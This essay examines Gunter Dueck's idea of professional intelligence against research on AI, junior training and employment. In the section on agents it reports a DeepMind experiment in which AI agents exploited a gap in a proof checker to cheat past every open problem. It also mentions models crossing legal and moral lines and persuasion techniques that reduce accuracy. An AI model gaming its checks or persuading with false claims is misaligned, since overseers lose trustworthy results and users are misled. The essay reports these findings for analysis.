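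A later paper by Joseph, Newman and others (2015) is a bigger problem for Dueck. They examined broad questionnaires that mix emotional skill with drive, sociability and confidence, and so resemble PQ more than any other instrument does. Once they controlled for established measures such as conscientiousness, extraversion and mental ability, the questionnaires predicted almost nothing more. A PQ test might well work, then, but mainly by measuring traits that existing tests already measure.

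The best evidence for Dueck's view is an experiment by Ben Weidmann and David Deming (2021). They randomly assigned people to several teams in turn and predicted each team's results from its members' individual skills. Some people repeatedly made their teams do better than predicted. These "team players" did not have higher IQs than the others, but they scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Social skill improved team performance about as much as IQ did, which is strong evidence that EQ matters, but not that it matters more than IQ. The teams also worked on short tasks in a laboratory.

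Employment and pay have moved in the direction Dueck expected. Deming (2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Jobs that demand both kinds of skill did particularly well. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues (2022) found that the pay premium for non-cognitive skills in Sweden rose between 1992 and 2013, most of all in the private sector and among high earners. Swedish army psychologists had assessed these skills in interviews with conscripts.

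Deming's explanation also helps answer the complaint that PQ is too much to expect of one person. In his model, colleagues trade tasks so that each can do what they do best, and social skills make the trading easier. A good planner who gets on with a good seller doesn't need to learn to sell. Employees would then need enough EQ to work with people who have the intelligences they lack, which is less to expect than all six from each person.

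IQ matters more in Dueck's own thinking than his slogan suggests. In *Diagnose DumbDown*, Dueck (2013) repeats an argument from *Professionelle Intelligenz* that a pupil with an IQ of 80 could not pass the Abitur, the German school-leaving examination, even after a hundred years of study. He tells teachers with an IQ of 110 that a pupil with 140 can likewise reach a level they cannot. They object that such a pupil only learns faster, but he disagrees. If he is right, empathy and willpower cannot make up for a lack of IQ in the most demanding work.

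Perhaps Dueck means that people need a certain IQ to enter a profession and that the other parts of professional intelligence determine who excels in it. This would fit his career among mathematicians and IBM engineers, nearly all of whom were clever, so cleverness could not explain why only some projects succeeded. But Mark Coward and Paul Sackett (1990) looked for a level above which more ability stops helping at work, and found that performance kept rising with ability in a roughly straight line.

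### Learning from a mentor

Schlosser compares Dueck's book with *Linchpin* (2010) by the American marketing author Seth Godin, and concludes that Dueck's professional is Godin's artist. Godin uses "linchpin" for an employee whom a firm can't do without. His example is a waiter whose attentiveness no manual could describe or reproduce, and who gives it to guests as a gift. Godin tells readers to decide to become linchpins, and to look for another workplace if theirs prevents it. Dueck, however, thinks people need experience guided by a mentor who is already a professional, and a decision alone doesn't provide a mentor.

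Dueck thinks schools do not provide one either. In his summary of the book in the 2014 volume of columns, he says that they train only the IQ, although employees have to communicate, sell and manage from their first day. He thinks that many families still raise children to earn the old school marks for conduct, diligence, participation and order, while children whose parents belong to the knowledge society have dramatically better chances in life.

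Good mentors are scarce, and Dueck thinks institutions put them in the wrong place. In *Die Besten sollen lehren!*, Dueck (2017) complains that schools give the best teachers to the final-year courses and leave the weak ones to the younger pupils, who can't defend themselves. In *Mensch kommt von innen!*, Dueck (2013) says mastery takes 10,000 hours of practice that the learner enjoys, or about six years of full-time work. He adds that far fewer people can awaken that enjoyment in others than there are management posts to fill.

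Dueck's forecast about automation makes his advice harder to follow, because in most offices the 10,000 hours of practice began with routine work. A junior who checks two hundred contracts against a list gradually learns what an odd contract looks like. Dueck worried that people would never get beyond *shu*, the apprentice's stage. If software takes over the routine work, beginners may not even reach that stage.

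Sebastian Klocker, the digitalisation expert of the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB, describes this problem in ÖGB's *Welche Jobs verändern sich durch KI?* (2026). He says that simple tasks have often been the "Lernzone" (learning zone) where beginners gained experience. Experienced staff may be glad to lose these tasks, but firms that automate them will have to create new ways for beginners to learn. Klocker does not expect mass unemployment, and he insists that a firm which uses AI to cut staff has made a business decision and could have decided otherwise. By the same reasoning, a firm could keep some simple work for trainees even when a machine does it more cheaply.

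Other observers doubt that the trainees will be there. In *2026 ist ein Schlüsseljahr, die KI wird alles verändern*, an interview published by the Austrian employment service AMS, Jürgen Bogner expects no mass dismissals in the short term, but says that firms are refilling fewer posts and that junior coding and simple computer work will disappear. Both men are making forecasts, though firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, which fits what they say.

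There is still little research on what beginners learn when they work with AI, and the findings are mixed. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and were not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations as well as code did better than those who only let it write the program.

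Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) had a more hopeful result. They studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies modelled on those of the best agents. Beginners gained the most, and when the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it. They seem to have picked up some of the experts' tacit knowledge from the software. But these agents were still talking to customers all day, and that practice disappears if the firm automates the conversations.

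Consulting is closer to the work Dueck has in mind. LMU Munich School of Management's *Starting a career with AI* (2026) describes research on junior consultants by Anne-Sophie Mayer, a professor of digital work. Juniors used to spend two or three years mainly on preparatory work, but now they join projects and visit clients earlier. This could help them develop EQ and AQ, since formatting slides doesn't teach anyone to calm a client. But they also ask a chatbot the questions they once asked senior colleagues. They get less feedback and solve fewer problems with others, and their managers find it harder to see what they don't know. Mayer's findings describe how juniors work and do not measure whether they end up less skilled.

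The consulting firm that Mayer studied now holds interim reviews in which juniors explain how they reached their results, and it runs courses in the basic skills that AI would otherwise let them skip. The reviews bring back some of the mentor's role but take up senior staff's time, and Mayer says managers often lack the time even to check a document in detail.

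## Whether generative AI can do what professional intelligence covers

Dueck's advice works only if computers remain worse than people at the abilities he recommends. A year before the book, he told the journalist Thomas Ramge in a Skype chat where he thought computers' limits lay. The chat appeared in *Wie wir eine kreative(re) Gesellschaft werden* (2010), by Baudson, Dobis and colleagues, which Ramge edited for a Berlin think tank. Dueck and Ramge were discussing art and creativity rather than jobs, so applying his answers to work in a bank or an insurance office is an extrapolation.

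Ramge asked whether a computer could have composed Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. Dueck had heard impressive "Fake-Beethovens", but he thought they lacked the whole. He said a computer can do only what is "schriftlich ausdrückbar" (expressible in writing) about Beethoven, and that creativity goes beyond that. He compared the computer to reinforced concrete, which makes new kinds of building possible but builds nothing by itself.

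When Ramge asked whether there would ever be artificial creativity, Dueck answered "Erst mal nicht!" (not for now). He said computers might soon surpass people in IQ and might then be creative at a level that people could not enjoy, just as he had never managed to enjoy Schönberg. They would have to want something before they could act on their own initiative, and for that they would probably need a body that feels pleasure and pain. He called this last idea far-fetched. He said people lacked the imagination to predict the next ten years. Around 2000 he had belonged to an IBM group that was supposed to imagine life in 2010, and everything it thought of existed a few years later.

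Even for Dueck, then, the limit was provisional, whereas someone who follows the book's advice needs it to hold for a whole career.

### Learning from examples

"Expressible in writing" can mean that someone can write down the rule, or that someone has written down the result. Generative AI can learn from results even when nobody has written down the rule. For example, it can learn from Beethoven's nine symphonies, although he left no instructions for composing like him.

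To train a language model, developers feed it an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next fragment. After every prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. After trillions of these adjustments, the numbers reflect regularities that nobody stated. Then people or automatic checks grade the model's answers, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to the better ones.

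A model can pick up tacit knowledge from examples of someone's work. Suppose that when a letter reports a death, an experienced claims handler always offers condolences before mentioning a form, but has never noticed the habit. She could not have described it to a programmer in 2010, but a model trained on ten thousand letters in which she does this will probably reproduce it. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied worked in much the same way.

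Dueck's point still applies to work that leaves no record. A manager who notices that the electrician has gone quiet in meetings is using information that is in no file, although recordings of the meetings would capture some of it. People and AI also learn differently, as Barbara Hammer describes in Welt der Physik's *KI lernt anders als Menschen*. On the job, a trainee may remember one furious client for life, whereas a model retains nothing from a conversation unless its operator stores it.

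Dueck (2017) treats the boundary less respectfully, at least in jest, in the column *Künstliche Partner, Eltern, Chefs und überhaupt*. He says he suspects that reprogramming people may not be so difficult, and suggests starting with an automatic front-seat passenger that flinches whenever the driver brakes and announces that the light is red. The column is satire from five years before ChatGPT, so it is not a verdict on generative AI, but it contains a serious objection to the 2010 interview. If much of what people do is repetitive, a machine can replace a good deal of it without capturing the whole person.

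### Creativity, empathy and persuasion

Computers now do well on simple tests of creativity. In *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked language models and 100,000 people to name words as different in meaning as possible. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average score than every model, and the top tenth led by a wider margin.

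*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, tested something closer to professional work. In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers who did not know the source had rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 experts, who each spent more than a hundred hours carrying one out. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. This supports Dueck's emphasis on "Gelingen", because the weaknesses appeared only when people tried to make the ideas work. However, the model dates from 2024, and a newer one might choose better ideas.

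Ideas generated with AI can also lack variety. When the same researchers had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found a similar effect among people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Ninety-four per cent of their ideas overlapped with one another, and nine participants independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A firm gains little from even a good idea if its competitors receive the same one.

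Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six generative AI models five written tests of emotional intelligence. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies. In a study by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), 556 participants rated an AI's written replies to people in distress as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from the AI.

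Knowing the source mattered more when participants described their own troubles. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) had an AI answer people's descriptions of emotional situations in their lives, and told some of them that a human had written the answer. People found the answers labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from answers that expressed shared feeling and care. Just suspecting that a person had used AI to help write an answer made participants value it less.

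These experiments measure only part of what Dueck calls EQ. In all of them, somebody has already put the feeling into words or at least turned it into a test question. At work, the harder step often comes earlier, when somebody has to notice that something is wrong even though a colleague says everything is fine.

Dueck listed selling and negotiating among the things that have little to do with IQ. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had about 1,200 Americans take a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either a language model or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the model about 68 per cent of the time and the human persuaders about 60 per cent.

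Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Winning a client with false claims is not professional intelligence in Dueck's sense.

Part of the social skill of negotiating can be put into written instructions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm negotiators reached more agreements, while dominant ones claimed a larger share for themselves, a pattern experienced human negotiators would recognise. The experiment does not show how people would react to a warm AI negotiator when their own money is at stake.

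### Responsibility, trust and presence

A professional's job includes taking responsibility for an answer as well as producing a good one. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply after the flight. When Moffatt took the case to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This argument is a new form of the "not my department" response in Dueck's opening pages. The tribunal rejected it in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt.

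People and companies therefore remain responsible, but this may not provide many jobs. One adviser can sign a thousand letters that software has written, and an adviser who has no time to read them is there mainly to take the blame if they are wrong.

Trust also depends on more than the quality of the answer. According to a headline on ingenieur.de's news page *Künstliche Intelligenz*, readers prefer texts by ChatGPT as long as they think a human wrote them. Dueck expected something like this in 2010, when he predicted that people would always regard only what goes beyond the tool as the highest art. That is a claim about what people value, so better software does not refute it. But Rubin's participants also marked down human messages that they suspected were machine-made. If that suspicion spreads, a warm email from an adviser will lose value too, and advisers may have to prove that they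 care by meeting clients in person, which is expensive because it takes time.

Moral judgement, which Dueck calls MQ, seems the part of professional intelligence most likely to remain human, because somebody has to decide what matters. The philosopher Markus Gabriel disagrees in part, arguing in Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* that AI can improve people's moral judgement, though he also thinks the technology should have limits. An adviser can consult a machine and still make the decision, but a client might then question paying extra for the adviser's judgement.

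### Acting without a body

Dueck thought a computer would need a will before it could act on its own. AI agents make this doubtful, because a person gives the agent a goal, and the agent pursues it over many steps that it chooses itself and carries out with software tools.

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers and answered customers, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, and staff talked it into discounts. It once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By the end of the year, newer models with better tools had largely stopped losing money, although staff could still trick them.

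More capable agents can go wrong more seriously. Stockhausen (2026), in *100 KI-Agenten von Google*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set a hundred agents to work on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the checking system, and 27 minutes later the agents had cheated their way through every open problem. Other agents exposed the cheating but could not stop it. In Dueck's terms, the agents had plenty of the drive he calls VQ but too little sense of what the task was for.

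AI partly meets Dueck's first condition for machine creativity, an intelligence above the human level, at least in mathematics, so the difficulty is not a lack of cleverness. hpd's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a report on a symposium in Nuremberg, notes that an AI has solved hundreds of extremely demanding mathematical problems. It also notes that models doing everyday tasks find ways to complete them that cross legal and moral lines.

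The neuroscientist and computer scientist Christoph von der Malsburg largely agrees with him on the second condition. In hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), he argues that machines cannot develop real autonomy unless they are anchored in a physical and social world. He may be right about autonomy in that strong sense. But employers usually want staff to pursue the firm's goals rather than invent their own, and an AI agent can do this without wanting anything.

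### What is left of the "solution"

AI agents have advanced most in software. In March 2025 the research group METR estimated that the best model could finish tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a 50% success rate. Agents now often finish tasks that would take such a person a day or more. In Dueck's slides, the software designer either drops to the level of a coder or becomes the provider of a "solution". Machines have since taken over much of the coder's work, and it is an open question whether they will also take over the solution provider's.

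A housing company, for example, might want an app for tenants to report faults. An agent may now write and test the app in an afternoon. A good consultant visits the buildings first and learns that tenants ring the caretaker because nobody answers the existing form. Two departments have been arguing for years about who pays for repairs at night. A new app would deliver complaints faster but leave this dispute unresolved. The company needs an agreement about who answers and who pays, along with a fairly simple program.

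AI can take over part of the consultant's work too. An agent can read ten thousand old fault reports, discover that half of them concern two lifts, and draft a compromise for the two departments. It can't easily learn what the caretaker says on the stairs. It also can't commit the departments to the compromise, because the company has not given it the authority, or answer for a lost report of a gas leak, because the law does not make it liable. The consultant's advantage in these last two tasks comes from authority and legal liability, not from human ability. A company could give an agent a budget and the right to decide, which would remove some of the consultant's protection.

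Somebody with high standards still has to check what AI programs produce. In a 2026 study by METR, software maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. The study used agents from 2024 to 2025, and current ones are better. But maintainers also have to consider whether colleagues will understand the code next year, which a test that checks only the program's output cannot measure.

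Programming also suits AI unusually well. A test shows within seconds whether a program works, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. Insurance advice may take ten years to prove right or wrong, and nobody can test it a million times. Progress in programming is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will master the other jobs in Dueck's table, though it shows what happens once good feedback is fast and plentiful.

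### Two views of what stays scarce

Economists and engineers have long described such machines in two ways. In one, which Köszegi traces to the computing pioneer Alan Turing in *Der überflüssige Mensch?*, machines imitate human thinking and replace inefficient, error-prone people. In the other, which she traces to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, machines take over what people find hard and leave them room for creative and meaningful work. Dueck shared Licklider's view in 2010, when he told Ramge that computers multiply what people can do as teams.

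The best economic argument for this hopeful view concerns complements, which are things that people use together. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that as AI lowers the price of prediction, human judgement about which outcomes matter becomes more valuable. Human contact could also become more valuable. If every firm can buy excellent analysis for almost nothing, clients will choose between firms by whom they trust and who comes in person when there is a problem. The abilities in Dueck's book would then be worth more than they were in 2011.

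But higher value per hour does not guarantee enough hours of work. Suppose a consultation takes four hours of analysis and one hour with the client, and AI takes over the analysis. An adviser can then see five clients in the time that one used to take. If cheaper advice attracts five times as many clients, every adviser keeps a job, but if it attracts only twice as many, three-fifths of the working hours disappear. Teutloff and Braesemann (2025) point out in *Resilienz statt Reskilling* that generative AI changes the balance of power between employees and employers as well as the demand for skills, so the advisers who remain may also see little of the gain.

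Axel Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*, disputes the basis of the hopeful view. Earlier machines took over only part of human work, first muscle power and later office routines, and new tasks in which people still had an advantage made up for the lost ones. Fersen argues that this compensation depends entirely on the human advantage. Once AI and robots that can learn also do the new tasks more cheaply, the compensation ends and most of today's paid work disappears without replacement. Becoming a better professional would then only delay the loss.

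Fersen reports the evidence against an early collapse fairly. In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots, which created new work integrating and checking them. Two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers could rule out effects of more than 2 per cent on pay or working hours. In a survey of almost 9,000 executives in seven countries, 78 per cent of firms used AI, with practically no net effect on employment over three years. In a German projection, the number of jobs after 15 years is about the same with or without a surge in AI, largely because of new business models. Fersen replies that these figures come from a phase in which people still have the advantage, and that the projection fails if machines run the new businesses too.

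That reply makes his argument hard to refute with current data, but it can be tested by watching who does the new tasks. In Denmark people check the chatbots, but in DeepMind's experiment the agents that exposed the cheating were already doing a job that AI had created. Who does the work also depends on cost. As Fersen concedes, human work remains worthwhile as long as machines are scarce and expensive, and factories and robots take much longer to build than software takes to spread. Some clients may also keep paying for a human because they prefer one, however well a machine performs.

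Nobody knows how long this phase will last. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals who are better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Somebody who is 25 today would then be in their late forties, with about twenty years left to work. Many occupations would be affected sooner, because the forecasts are for when AI reaches this level in all of them, and a firm can replace an average adviser well before software outperforms the best.
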